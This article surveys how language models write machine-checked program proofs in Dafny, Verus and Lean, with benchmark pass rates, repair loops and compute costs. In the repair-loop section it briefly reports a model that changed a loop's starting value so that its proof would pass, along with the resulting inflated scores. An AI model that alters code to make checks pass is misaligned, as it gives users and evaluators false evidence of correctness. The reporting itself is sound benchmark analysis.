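# Success rates and compute cost of language models writing machine-checked program proofs

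## How a program proof is written and checked by machine

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a precise written statement requires. A proof covers every input the statement allows, while testing can expose bugs only on the inputs chosen for the test. Labour has long been the obstacle to formal verification, and Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) estimated in *DafnyBench* that verifying code can easily take more than ten times the human work of writing it.

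Large language models now write a growing share of program proofs, and a separate program, the verifier, checks them. A wrong proof wastes time and money, but a sound verifier rejects it. An accepted proof shows that the program does what the programmer wanted only if the written statement correctly describes what that is.

### Summing an array

The following example is in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier built in. It adds up the first n elements of an array.

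```
function Sum(a: array<int>, n: int): int
  requires 0 <= n <= a.Length
  reads a
{
  if n == 0 then 0 else Sum(a, n - 1) + a[n - 1]
}

method SumFirst(a: array<int>, n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires 0 <= n <= a.Length
  ensures s == Sum(a, n)
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant s == Sum(a, i)
  {
    s := s + a[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The function `Sum` defines the sum mathematically. The sum of no elements is 0, and the sum of the first n elements is the sum of the first n − 1 plus the last. The method `SumFirst` computes this sum with a loop. The two lines under its name are its *specification*, the formal statement of what it must do. The `requires` line is a *precondition*, which the caller must guarantee. Here, n must be between zero and the length of the array. The `ensures` line is a *postcondition*, which must hold when the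 method returns. In this case, the result s must equal the sum defined by `Sum`.

Without the two `invariant` lines, Dafny rejects the method and reports that it could not prove the postcondition, even though the code is correct. Dafny does not run the loop; it has to cover all possible runs, and nothing in the text fixes how many times the loop repeats. Unrolling the loop does not help in general. For a similar summing loop in course notes from the University of Washington's *Practice* page, unrolling five iterations covers every case if the input is capped at 5, but no finite number is enough without a cap.

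A *loop invariant* closes this gap. It is a condition that holds before the loop starts and again after every pass through the body. The rule behind it comes from the logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969, which Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, set out as the basis for verifying ordinary loop-based code. Write {P} C {Q} for the claim that if P holds before the code C runs, Q holds afterwards. With I for the invariant and B for the loop condition, the rule is:

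from {I ∧ B} C {I}, infer {I} while B do C {I ∧ ¬B}

For `SumFirst` this leaves three things to prove. The invariant about s holds at the start because i and s are both 0 and `Sum(a, 0)` is 0 by definition. Each pass preserves it because adding a[i] to s turns `Sum(a, i)` into `Sum(a, i + 1)`, and i goes up by one to match. When the loop ends, i < n is false and i ≤ n still holds, so i equals n and the invariant becomes the postcondition. The Verus tutorial uses the same argument for a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n. Dafny also proves that the loop terminates, and for a loop this simple it automatically infers the decreasing quantity, n − i.

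A small mistake in an invariant can make the proof fail. The natural-looking bound i < n fails because the last pass leaves i equal to n. If the programmer leaves out the bounds, Dafny reports that i might be outside the array. The Dafny tutorial shows both errors, one with a simple counter and the other with a search through an array. The opening example in Gloeckle and colleagues is also an array sum, and the model's invariant lacks the upper bound on i.

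An *assertion* states that something holds at one point in the program. After the loop above, `assert i == n;` would pass. Programmers use assertions to test what the verifier can prove, but an assertion can also be an intermediate step in the proof. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) describes a method that checks whether a key occurs exactly once in an array. The invariants were sufficient, but Dafny still needed an assertion of something obvious to a human reader, that the whole array equals the slice from its start to its full length. Invariants and assertions together are called *annotations*; Loughridge and colleagues call them hints.

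Annotations of this kind carry little risk because the verifier proves every one of them. The specification carries more risk because the verifier does not check that it captures what the programmer intended. For example, the Dafny tutorial has a method meant to return the absolute value of a number, with the single postcondition that the result is not negative. A body that always returns 0 satisfies this postcondition, so the proof is valid even though the method does not compute the absolute value.

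### Solver-backed verifiers and proof assistants

Some tools, including Dafny and Verus (which verifies programs in the systems language Rust), turn the annotated program into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether formulas about integers, arrays and the like can be true. Dafny uses Boogie for the translation and the solver Z3 for the search. The language model writes the code and annotations, and the solver finds all of the reasoning in between. In `SumFirst`, the model would supply two lines of proof.

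Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq (now named Rocq) require more of the proof to be written out than Dafny or Verus does. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Dafny or Verus file interleaves code and proof, whereas a Lean file puts the program in a definition and the claim about it, with its proof, in a separate theorem. The proof consists mostly of *tactics*, commands that break a goal into smaller goals or finish one off. The model has to choose the tactics and often find helper lemmas too.

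Lean can automate much of the proof for the array sum. *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen*, a Lean tutorial on a tactic for programs with loops, has the user supply the invariant that the running total equals the sum of the elements seen so far. Lean then generates three goals, one for the start of the loop, one for each step and one for the end, and the automatic tactic `grind` proves them all. The tutorial also gives a traditional proof of the same theorem, which rewrites the loop as an operation on a list, generalises the claim to any starting total and uses induction. That proof is just as short, but it depends on the loop having a small body and no early exit.

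Solver-based verifiers and proof assistants differ most in the information they give the model after a failure. Verus' *Devising Loop Invariants* shows the output for a Fibonacci loop without invariants, which consists of the error "postcondition not satisfied" and a warning of possible arithmetic overflow, since Verus accounts for the limited size of machine integers. These messages locate the problem but give no further information. In Dafny, an error can mean that the code and specification disagree, or that both are fine and the solver did not find a proof. According to the tutorial, these cases can be hard to tell apart. Gloeckle and colleagues go further and call solver failures uninterpretable. A proof assistant displays the remaining goal and the facts available for proving it. In the array sum, for instance, Lean shows the fact that the elements so far add up to b, and the goal of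 proving that those elements plus the current one add up to b plus the current one. The invariant needs strengthening if the available facts are too few to prove the goal, and it is too strong if the goal is false.

A model gets this advantage only if it can see the remaining goals. A person working in Lean sees them after every change, but Bursuc and colleagues note that their set-up passed this information to the model only five times per task.

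Anyone who relies on a Dafny or Verus proof must trust the translation into formulas and the solver, both of which are large programs. In Lean, a small program called the kernel rechecks the finished proof, so users do not have to trust the tactics that produced it, however complex they are. The kernel cannot, however, detect a bad specification. Lean (2026) lists a reference kernel in C++ and independent ones in Rust and in Lean itself, and if two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug.

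The division is no longer strict. WybeCoder, built by Gloeckle and colleagues, works inside Lean but first sends each proof obligation to a solver, cvc5. The language model writes step-by-step proofs only for the obligations that cvc5 cannot settle.

### The repair loop

Few experiments give a model a single try. The software around the model, or *harness*, returns the verifier's errors and requests a corrected version, an arrangement known as a *repair loop*. Bursuc and colleagues publish theirs in full:

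1. The harness fills a prompt template with the task file, which holds the specification and marked gaps for the code and any helper lemmas. The prompt forbids shortcuts and requires exactly one replacement for each gap.
2. The model returns its replacements, and the harness inserts them into the original file. The specification itself stays out of the model's reach.
3. The harness searches the replacements for forbidden shortcuts. Examples are `assume(false)`, from which a solver can conclude anything, and Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof.
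4. The harness runs the verifier on the completed file.
5. If the file passes both checks, the loop stops with a success.
6. If not, the harness fills a repair template with the original file, the failed version and the error messages, and calls the model again.
7. After a fixed number of rounds the loop stops with a failure. The limit was five for most tasks, one initial attempt and four retries, and ten for a set of problems on large-number arithmetic.

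Bursuc and colleagues did not restart any task with a clean history, so each run was a single series of attempts. They say a model might get stuck with a bad approach.

Loughridge and colleagues used a looser version. Their model returned the entire program with annotations added, and had up to ten attempts. An attempt succeeded if Dafny verified the program, all preconditions and postconditions remained, and the text contained no command to turn off verification. These conditions allow the model to change the body of the program, which can produce false passes. Banerjee and colleagues found that a model had changed a loop's starting value from a + 1 to a so that its proof would pass. Their harness uses Dafny's parser to strip the annotations from each candidate and compares the remaining code with the original.

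Banerjee and colleagues also reduce the number of model attempts by repairing some candidates without the model. Models tend to add invariants that the proof does not need and that the loop does not preserve. The harness deletes these and reruns the verifier. If that fails, it prompts the model again with the earlier attempts and relevant items from a list of eight general proof hints.

WybeCoder can split the loop among agents working in parallel. It extracts the proof obligations from a candidate program and gives each to its own agent. An agent that finds its obligation unprovable can request a change to the invariant or the code, and finished proofs carry over to the new version where they still apply.

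### Three tasks with separate pass rates

Published pass rates come from three different tasks, and a figure for one of them says little about the others.

The narrowest task is proving existing code correct. Loughridge and colleagues took Dafny programs that verified, deleted every invariant and assertion without marking where they had been, and had models restore enough of them for the programs to verify again. The models can't change the code, so their annotations must fit the loops as written, however awkward.

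In *vericoding*, a term from Bursuc and colleagues, the model receives a formal specification and writes both the code and the proof. This takes more text than proving existing code, but it is not necessarily harder, because the model can replace a clever algorithm with a plain one that is easier to prove. Bursuc and colleagues let the model change the code between attempts for this reason.

In the broadest task, the model starts from a plain-language request and also writes the specification. Passing the verifier is then not enough, because the model can write a weak specification and easily prove that the program meets it, as with the absolute value function that always returned 0. A person or another program has to judge whether the specification matches the request.

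Results reported under the same benchmark name can come from different tasks. Bursuc and colleagues ran the original DafnyBench, which tests proving existing code, and also removed the code from many of its programs to make vericoding tasks. They removed the specification-writing part from two Lean benchmarks, CLEVER and VERINA. Even on the same task, success rates differ widely between Dafny, Verus and Lean.

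### Units of success and cost

An *attempt* is one candidate the harness submits to the verifier. Banerjee and colleagues count a candidate and its pruned version as the same attempt. The *call budget*, K, is the maximum number of model calls the harness allows on one task. In a plain repair loop, each attempt takes one call, but an agent that can search libraries or read files may make many calls between attempts. Parallel runs multiply the budget. Gloeckle and colleagues state theirs as turns times agents, so 16 agents with 32 turns each have a budget of 512 turns per problem.

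The *pass rate* is the share of tasks for which the verifier accepted a valid answer within the stated budget. A pass rate is hard to interpret without its budget, since further attempts can only raise it. The *model union* is the share of tasks that at least one of several models solved. If two models each solve 50 out of 100 tasks, including 30 that both solve, their union is 70%. Achieving that rate requires running both models.

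A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one, and providers usually charge by the token. A count of *unique tokens* includes each piece of input and output once. The model may process many more tokens than this, because many harnesses resend the whole conversation with every call. For example, if the prompt is 3,000 tokens, each answer is 1,000 and each error message between attempts is 500, five attempts use 10,000 unique tokens, but the model processes 35,000.

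*Cost per verified program* is total spending on all tasks, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. If 100 tasks cost $60 and 40 of them succeed, each verified program costs $1.50. Dividing by all 100 tasks instead gives $0.60, the average cost per task attempted.

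## Adding proof annotations to existing Dafny programs

### The first small test sets

The earliest Dafny test sets for language models were small and easy. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to check whether a program's code, formal annotations and plain-English summary agreed. Its test set had 66 hand-written textbook programs. According to Loughridge and colleagues, the checker accepted 87% of the correct programs and rejected all the incorrect ones. They also note that each program has only one function and that some specifications repeat the algorithm.

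In early 2024, Misu, Lopes and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate 153 problems from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, into Dafny. Loughridge and colleagues warn that a set made this way may leave out problems that GPT-4 could not verify.

Both sets are now nearly solved as tests of annotation. Banerjee and colleagues used their DafnyPro harness to have Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, restore missing annotations. It succeeded on every Clover program and 98.7% of the MBPP-derived ones. The 87% from 2023 measures the reliability of a consistency check, so it is not comparable with these results.

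### DafnyBench

Loughridge and colleagues wanted a larger benchmark with programs that people had written for their own purposes. They collected about 15,000 public Dafny files from GitHub, all from before the end of 2023, and removed near-copies. To compare two files, they treated each as a set of short runs of consecutive symbols and estimated the overlap between the sets, known as the Jaccard index:

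J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

About 5,000 files remained. Loughridge and colleagues removed the files that Dafny could not verify, along with Clover's own, which left 1,112. They then kept only the files with a postcondition and at least one invariant or assertion, which left 556. They added 62 programs from Clover and 164 from the MBPP-derived set, for a total of 782 programs and about 53,000 lines. The average program has two methods and 1,916 characters, of which 261 are annotation text.

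The model has ten attempts to restore the deleted invariants and assertions without changing the specification or turning off verification. In 2024, each answer could have at most 4,096 tokens, the lowest output limit of any model tested. The longest program has 28,736 characters, so it almost certainly could not fit in one answer.

The table gives the 2024 results. The last column is an estimate for the programs that need annotations.

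| Model | All 782 programs | Programs that need annotations |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 26.9% | 0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 28.0% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 44% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.8% | 45% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% | 56% |

The first row matters because Dafny can verify more than a quarter of the programs after the harness removes every annotation. A model can pass on these programs by returning the text unchanged. Such programs make up 20% of those from GitHub, 37% of those from Clover and 44% of those derived from MBPP. Almost all the programs CodeLlama passed were of this kind, and Loughridge and colleagues found that it failed to add annotations where Dafny needed them.

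If p is the pass rate on all programs and b is the rate with no model, the pass rate on the remaining programs is:

(p − b) / (1 − b)

For Claude 3 Opus, this is (67.8 − 26.9) / (100 − 26.9), or about 56%, assuming the model never breaks a program that would have passed unchanged.

### The 2025 rerun

Bursuc and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with ten attempts and the original prompts and success conditions. According to Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the rerun accessed all models through OpenRouter, a single interface to many companies' models. Each model therefore had the same prompts and repair loop, but the models did not all attempt the same number of programs.

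| Model | Programs attempted | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 782 | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 782 | 85.2% |
| Grok Code | 782 | 82.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 278 | 81.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 437 | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 621 | 73.8% |
| GPT-5 | 768 | 72.0% |
| Model union | 782 | 96.8% |

Bursuc and colleagues used a random sample when they could not run a model on the full set. Sampling should not bias the score, but it makes the score less precise. GLM-4.5's standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, twice that of Claude Opus 4.1, so it is unclear from the table whether GLM-4.5 or Grok Code is better.

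Bursuc and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low score of 72.0% to a different cause, the token limit. The limit on each answer was now 8,196 tokens, and recent models use many tokens for reasoning before they answer. When a model hit the limit, the harness retried the same attempt up to three times and then recorded a failure. The score therefore probably understates what GPT-5 could do.

The union leaves about 25 programs unsolved. Three models had ten attempts at every program in the set, so at least 30 attempts failed on each unsolved program. Some models skipped part of the set, and running them on all of it could only have enlarged the union.

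Counting only the programs that need annotations, Claude Opus 4.1's success rate falls from 89.2% to about 85%, compared with 56% for Claude 3 Opus. This assumes that the baseline is still 26.9%. It may have changed, because Loughridge and colleagues selected the programs with Dafny 4.3.0 and the rerun used version 4.11.0. Even with a baseline of 35%, Claude Opus 4.1 would solve 83% of the programs that need annotations.

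Tan calls the result "important but also limited". Each DafnyBench task is a single file with a working program and a finished specification, so the score is not direct evidence of how well a model can repair a bad specification or work in a large repository.

### Searching for one annotation at a time

In the standard set-up, a model has to write an annotation and put it in the right place. *dafny-annotator* (Poesia, Loughridge and Amin, 2024) leaves the placement to a search program. In each round, the model proposes several annotations without positions. The tool tries invariants on every loop and assertions after every statement, and keeps the first combination of annotation and position that Dafny accepts. It stops when Dafny can prove the postcondition, or after five rounds.

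For `SumFirst`, the tool would have to find the bounds on `i` first, because Dafny cannot accept `s == Sum(a, i)` without them. The search would fail if Dafny could prove two invariants only together, since it adds them one at a time. On the other hand, the model cannot change the code.

Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned small open models for this task. To make training examples, they removed the last annotation from an annotated program and had the model predict it, then repeated this until no annotations were left. Human-written Dafny is scarce, so they also generated a synthetic collection called DafnySynth. GPT-4o generated ideas for programs, then wrote, annotated and slightly modified the programs, while Dafny checked the results. This produced 699 programs with 1,107 annotations for $10 in API charges. Only 46 of the programs were fully verified, but Dafny had accepted every annotation,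 so the others were usable for training too.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, started at 15.7%. Training on 1,000 human-written programs did not improve this. DafnySynth alone raised it to 27.7%, and the two collections together raised it to 50.6%. CodeLlama 7B, by contrast, went from 6.0% to 39.8% with the human-written programs, and adding DafnySynth made no further difference. The evidence that synthetic data helps therefore comes largely from one model and a small test, in which each program counted for 1.2 percentage points.

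The 83 programs in that test came from 326 that Poesia and colleagues had held out from a collection of 1,326, after excluding all those that Dafny could verify without annotations. The 50.6% is therefore more comparable to Claude 3 Opus's 56% than to that model's headline score of 67.8%, although the programs were not the same.

### What DafnyPro adds

DafnyPro goes back to having the model return the whole program. As well as rejecting any answer that changes the code, it prunes invariants and supplies general proof hints. With ten attempts, Banerjee and colleagues reached 86.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 85.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also measured how much each change contributed on DafnyBench, in percentage points:

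| Change | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing benchmark files | +3.6 | +4.0 |
| Pruning invariants | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| Adding proof hints | +10.0 | +10.9 |

Subtracting these gains leaves about 69% and 68% for a plain repair loop, hardly better than Claude 3 Opus's 67.8% in 2024, even though both models are newer. A stricter check may partly explain this, since Banerjee and colleagues say that answers with altered code inflated earlier scores. The 2025 rerun used the original success conditions, so its 89.2% could be inflated in the same way.

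The repairs were necessary because the original script damaged the surrounding text when it removed annotations, and 70 of the 782 programs no longer compiled. Some of these tasks are still possible, because a model that returns a complete program can sometimes fix the damage. But the 26.9% baseline may be too low, because a file that does not compile cannot verify, and some of the 70 might pass without annotations once repaired.

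In one example of pruning, a method scans an array and returns a position p. The model added a loop invariant that p equals the last position when the loop reaches the end of the array, but the code sets p to that value only after the loop. Dafny accepted the program as soon as DafnyPro deleted the invariant. If deleting invariants does not lead to a proof, DafnyPro restores them so that the model can try to correct any that the proof needs.

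The eight hints contributed most. On a Dafny version of HumanEval, another set of short Python exercises, they added 34 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The hints cover issues that recur across many programs, so a good part of the models' failures seems to have come from not knowing what Dafny needs a person to spell out. An expert wrote the hints by hand, but Banerjee and colleagues show that a model can extract hints by comparing failed attempts with correct solutions.

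Banerjee and colleagues used attempts by the larger models to train two small models from Alibaba's open Qwen family. Running inside DafnyPro with five attempts per program, the 7B model solved 68% of 197 held-out programs and the 14B model solved 70%. They compare the 68% with the roughly 50% that dafny-annotator achieved, but this comparison favors the newer model. Their description of the 197 programs does not mention excluding those that verify without added annotations. If such programs make up the usual 26.9%, then 68% corresponds to about 56% on the rest, and most of the lead disappears. *ATLAS* (2025) reports that another fine-tuned 7B Qwen model solved 56.9% of the full benchmark after five attempts, or about 41% after the same adjustment.

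### Whether DafnyBench still separates models

In the newest published result, from June 2026, *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%) with Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 20 attempts. That is 3.5 points above the 89.2% that Claude Opus 4.1 had already reached in a plain repair loop. The paper reports a gain of 6.5 points over the best earlier result because it uses DafnyPro as the comparison.

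Models' scores on DafnyBench still differ when they get a single attempt at each program. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 68.5% of the programs, and GPT-5.5 passed about 54% at both low and medium reasoning effort. The differences shrink with repeated attempts, with GPT-5.5 reaching 85.3% at low effort and 88.9% at medium.

A gap of a few points at this level is weak evidence that one model is better, because the rules can shift a score by as much. When Breen and colleagues also allowed GPT-5.5 to write helper lemmas, its score at medium effort rose from 88.9% to 92.0%, almost matching Gemini 3.1 Pro's score under the standard rules. Repairing the damaged files raised scores by about as much in the DafnyPro experiments. DafnyBench is therefore no longer a good basis for ranking strong models that use a repair loop.

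Another test suggests that writing lemmas is still difficult for models. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together solved 108 of 110 Dafny programs within eight attempts, writing both the specifications and the annotations. They failed on fast modular exponentiation and prime factorisation, for which the human solutions needed 4 and 10 lemmas. DafnyBench tests lemma writing only lightly because its harness leaves the original lemmas in the file.

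### Contamination from public GitHub

Most DafnyBench programs were public on GitHub, with their annotations, before the benchmark existed. Companies train models on code from GitHub, so a model may have been trained on the benchmark's answers. Loughridge and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate scores. They list the source repositories and ask developers not to train on them, but outsiders generally cannot check whether a company has complied. Newer models may also have been trained on the benchmark itself, which has been public since 2024.

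*VERINA* (2025), a Lean benchmark, checked for direct overlap by searching The Stack, a public training collection of about 550 million code files from GitHub, for any ten consecutive tokens from its Lean solutions. It found none. The same search would very probably find matches for DafnyBench, given where its programs came from. A match would show only that a model could have been trained on a program, not whether it had memorized it.

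The first-attempt scores are some evidence that memorization is not the main reason for high scores. A model that could reproduce the original files would usually pass on the first attempt, but GPT-5.5 at medium effort passed only 54.6% that way, almost the same as Claude 3 Opus two years earlier. It gained another 34 points in a repair loop. This does not rule out contamination, since a partly memorized proof could make the repairs easier.

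In their vericoding experiments, Bursuc and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67.0% of the Dafny tasks they had made from DafnyBench programs and 66.6% of those with specifications they had newly generated from Python problems. If memorised programs gave the model a large advantage, its success rate on the DafnyBench tasks might have been noticeably higher. This is another rough comparison, because the two groups may not be equally difficult and the Python problems were also public.

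Training a model on one part of DafnyBench and testing it on another can inflate its score if the two parts contain similar programs. Banerjee and colleagues kept their 197 test programs, and all attempts at them, out of the training data, but similar programs may have remained in it. Bursuc and colleagues classed 42.2% of their 443 DafnyBench-derived tasks as near-duplicates, although they had split some large files into several tasks, which may explain some of the duplicates. The 68% and 70% for the small Qwen models could therefore be too high as estimates for unfamiliar code.

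## Proving existing code in Verus and Coq

Models have seen little Verus code, which makes memorisation less of a concern but also makes Verus harder for them to write. In *AutoVerus*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) counted fewer than ten GitHub projects written for Verus, compared with hundreds each for Dafny, Lean and Coq. The task is otherwise the same as in DafnyBench, where the code and specification stay fixed and the model adds what the verifier needs.

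### What Verus needs beyond Dafny

Here is the array sum from the opening example, rewritten in Verus for 32-bit numbers:

```
spec fn sum(a: Seq<u32>, n: int) -> int
    decreases n,
{
    if n <= 0 { 0 } else { sum(a, n - 1) + a[n - 1] }
}

fn sum_first(a: &Vec<u32>, n: usize) -> (r: u64)
    requires n <= a.len(), n <= 1000,
    ensures r == sum(a@, n as int),
{
    let mut s: u64 = 0;
    let mut i: usize = 0;
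    while i < n
        invariant
            i <= n,
            s == sum(a@, i as int),
            n <= a.len(),
            n <= 1000,
            s <= i * 0xffff_ffff,
        decreases n - i,
    {
        s = s + a[i] as u64;
        i = i + 1;
    }
    s
}
```

The model writes five invariants in Verus, compared with two in Dafny. It also writes a `decreases` line naming the shrinking quantity, which Dafny inferred automatically.

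The last invariant is needed to rule out integer overflow. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, but a Rust `u64` has one, so Verus requires a proof that `s + a[i]` never exceeds it. The invariant bounds the running total by i times the largest 32-bit number, which is far below the 64-bit limit because n is at most 1,000.

The invariants `n <= a.len()` and `n <= 1000` only repeat the preconditions. To keep verification fast, Verus by default checks the body of a loop without facts established outside it, so the model has to state them again. Also for speed, Verus leaves out many basic facts about sequences unless an assertion brings them in. In a digit-counting program from Yang, Li and colleagues, the proof needs an assertion that the whole text equals its slice from start to end, similar to the one in the DafnyPro example.

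Proof-only types cause many of the syntax errors. The types `int` and `Seq` exist only in specifications and proofs, so the model must write `i as int` to convert a machine integer and `a@` to convert a Rust vector into a mathematical sequence. GPT-4o often wrote ordinary Rust slices in these places, which Verus rejects. Models also often call executable functions in annotations, where even harmless ones are not allowed.

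Ownership, Rust's system for controlling which part of a program may change a piece of data, mostly makes proofs shorter. The Rust compiler already prevents two parts of a program from changing the same data unexpectedly, and Verus builds on that. The Verus version of `Sum`, for example, doesn't need the line `reads a`, which the Dafny version needed to specify what memory it depends on. But ownership also requires more notation. For example, a precondition about data that a function will change must refer to the data's earlier value with `old(...)`, and models get this wrong.

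The combined effect seems large. Bursuc and colleagues had models write both the code and the proof, and found success rates of 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny on largely overlapping sets of tasks.

### AutoVerus, phase by phase

Yang, Li and colleagues built Verus-Bench from 150 small programs. They translated 78 from the Dafny version of MBPP, 38 from Diffy, a C benchmark of array loops, and 11 from Clover. The other 23 came mostly from Verus tutorials and libraries. They rejected 88 candidates that Verus could verify without annotations, so the pass rate, unlike DafnyBench scores, doesn't need to be corrected for such programs.

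Their system, AutoVerus, trains nothing. It wraps GPT-4o in prompts that contain the advice of experienced Verus users, and works in three phases.

In the generation phase, the model writes only loop invariants and produces five candidates per call. A checking tool discards any candidate that changes the code or the specification. AutoVerus ranks the rest by how many functions Verus could verify, then by how few errors remained. It tries adding annotations from lower-ranked candidates to the best one, and it deletes invariants that do not hold. In one array program, the best candidate lacked a limit on the array's size and failed the overflow check. Another candidate lacked the array's length, but the merged version passed. Merging produced a correct proof for 14 tasks where every candidate had failed on its own.

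The refinement phase runs four prompts in a fixed order, each aimed at one common mistake. In response, the model copies preconditions into the loops, adds missing array lengths, corrects the range of "for all" statements, and looks for invariants that apply to only some loop iterations.

In the debugging phase, AutoVerus picks one verifier error at a time and sends it to a prompt written for that type of error. It starts with type errors, then array bounds and overflow, because Verus does not attempt some other proofs until those are fixed. It keeps a repair if the targeted error is gone and every function that verified before still does. In this phase, the model can also write assertions and lemmas. For a Fibonacci program, it deleted a false invariant, then wrote a lemma that Fibonacci numbers never decrease, which it needed to rule out overflow. Proving that lemma took three more rounds.

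The table shows where each solved task was finished.

| Source | Tasks | Generation | Refinement | Debugging | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clover | 11 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Diffy | 38 | 26 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| MBPP | 78 | 36 | 4 | 28 | 10 |
| Tutorials and libraries | 23 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 150 | 78 | 22 | 37 | 13 |

The pass rate was 91.3% (137 tasks) with up to three complete runs per task, and 81.3% (122 tasks) after the first run.

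AutoVerus made an average of 8.8 model calls per task. About half the tasks took two calls or fewer, and a few took more than 40. One call can return five candidates, and GPT-4o wrote 2,637 candidates in all, or about 18 per task. The experiment used 3 million input tokens and 1.5 million output tokens and cost about $37 including failures, or 27 cents per verified program. AutoVerus averaged 70 seconds per task on a sample of 30 tasks, and could solve 81 tasks with a limit of 30 seconds each.

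Without this structure, GPT-4o solved 67 tasks in up to ten minutes each, even though its prompt summarised the same expert advice and included the answers to four of the tasks. The specialised debugging prompts explain part of the difference. When Yang, Li and colleagues replaced them with one general prompt that was given the whole error report, it solved only 17 of the 37 tasks that had needed debugging.

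Six of the 13 failures involved overflow. One program adds 64-bit numbers into a 128-bit total. The human proof bounds the total by the number of elements times the largest possible element, as the last invariant in `sum_first` does. GPT-4o tried and failed to prove directly that the total would fit. Five other failures involved GPT-4o's insufficient knowledge of some Verus library functions, and the remaining two involved complicated logic.

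### Training a smaller model with SAFE

In *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024) made up for scarce training data by generating it, rather than by using long expert prompts. Their system, SAFE, began with 45,395 small functions from two public programming collections. GPT-4o converted 21,398 of them into the part of Rust that Verus supports. Models then wrote specifications, and a filter kept the 19,017 that agreed with at least 80% of the test cases and rejected at least 60% of deliberately wrong outputs.

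The proofs were harder to get. A month of continuous calls to GPT-4o produced just over a thousand verified functions. Chen and colleagues trained an open model on these, had it write more proofs, kept the ones Verus accepted, and trained it again. After three rounds they had 9,706 verified functions. They also built 10,486 examples to teach the model to repair its own proofs, each containing a failed proof, the verifier's errors, and a later correct proof.

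The table shows results on 139 tasks from an earlier version of Verus-Bench. The SAFE model here is based on DeepSeekCoder, an open model with 33 billion parameters.

| Samples per task | GPT-4o with a long prompt | SAFE | SAFE with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9% | 43.2% | – |
| 2 | 30.9% | 46.8% | 49.6% |
| 10 | 41.0% | 54.0% | – |
| 100 | 46.8% | 59.7% | 70.5% |

The 70.5% comes from ten initial proofs and up to ten repairs of each, so the true maximum is 110 samples. Further rounds of repair added less than one percentage point. AutoVerus scored higher in a single run on the 150-task version, but it used a much larger model and made several calls per task.

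On a second test of 1,435 tasks, SAFE solved 43.8% with one sample, and GPT-4o with the long prompt solved 2.9%. This gap probably exaggerates SAFE's advantage, because the test programs came from one of the collections used in training and SAFE's own specification generator wrote their specifications.

When Chen and colleagues dropped the specification filter for the last round of training data, single-sample success fell from 43.2% to 30.2%. Weak specifications often have trivial proofs, and a model learns little from those. According to *PAgE 2026 Keynote*, a set of notes on a talk by Shan Lu, a later system from the same group, VeruSyn, uses about 6.9 million synthetic verified programs. AlphaVerus also reuses its own verified programs, but as examples in the prompt instead of training data. It writes code and proof together.

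### Whole data structures with VeriStruct

AutoVerus and SAFE work on one function with a given specification. Verifying a data structure takes more than this because its functions share hidden data and must all interpret it the same way. *VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun et al., 2025) gives the model Rust code and unit tests, and has it write the specifications as well as the proofs.

To verify a ring buffer, a fixed-size array that stores a queue and wraps around at the end, VeriStruct first has the model write a *view*, a mathematical description of the contents. A good view contains the stored elements in order and the capacity, but not where in the array the queue begins. The model's first version sometimes copied every field of the data structure, which would have complicated every later specification, so VeriStruct prompts it for a more abstract one. The model then writes a *type invariant*,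 a condition that every valid buffer satisfies, such as both position markers lying inside the array. Next, it writes specifications for each function and proof annotations. A planner skips the steps a module does not need, and a repair loop runs for up to five rounds to fix errors.

With OpenAI's o1 model, VeriStruct solved 10 of 11 modules and verified 128 of 129 functions, counting test functions. Each module took 3 to 13 model calls (about 7.6 on average), with three samples per call, and 18 seconds to 12 minutes (about 5 minutes on average). Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, solved 8 modules and verified 102 functions with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both systems used a little over 20,000 tokens per module.

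This result of 10 out of 11 is not comparable with a pass rate on fixed specifications. The unit tests give some protection against empty specifications, because Verus must prove the tests' assertions from the specifications alone. A specification can still be wrong about behaviour the tests don't cover.

### Proofs from real systems

The most informative current results come from code that people verified for use in operating systems, storage and distributed systems. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 functions and lemmas from eight such projects, each in a file with everything it depends on and with all the proofs removed.

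These tasks are larger than those in Verus-Bench and need different kinds of proof. The average task has 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 in Verus-Bench, and the human proof has 54 lines, compared with 11. Loop invariants make up 64% of the proof text in Verus-Bench and under 2% here. These proofs rely mostly on lemmas, induction and reasoning about individual bits.

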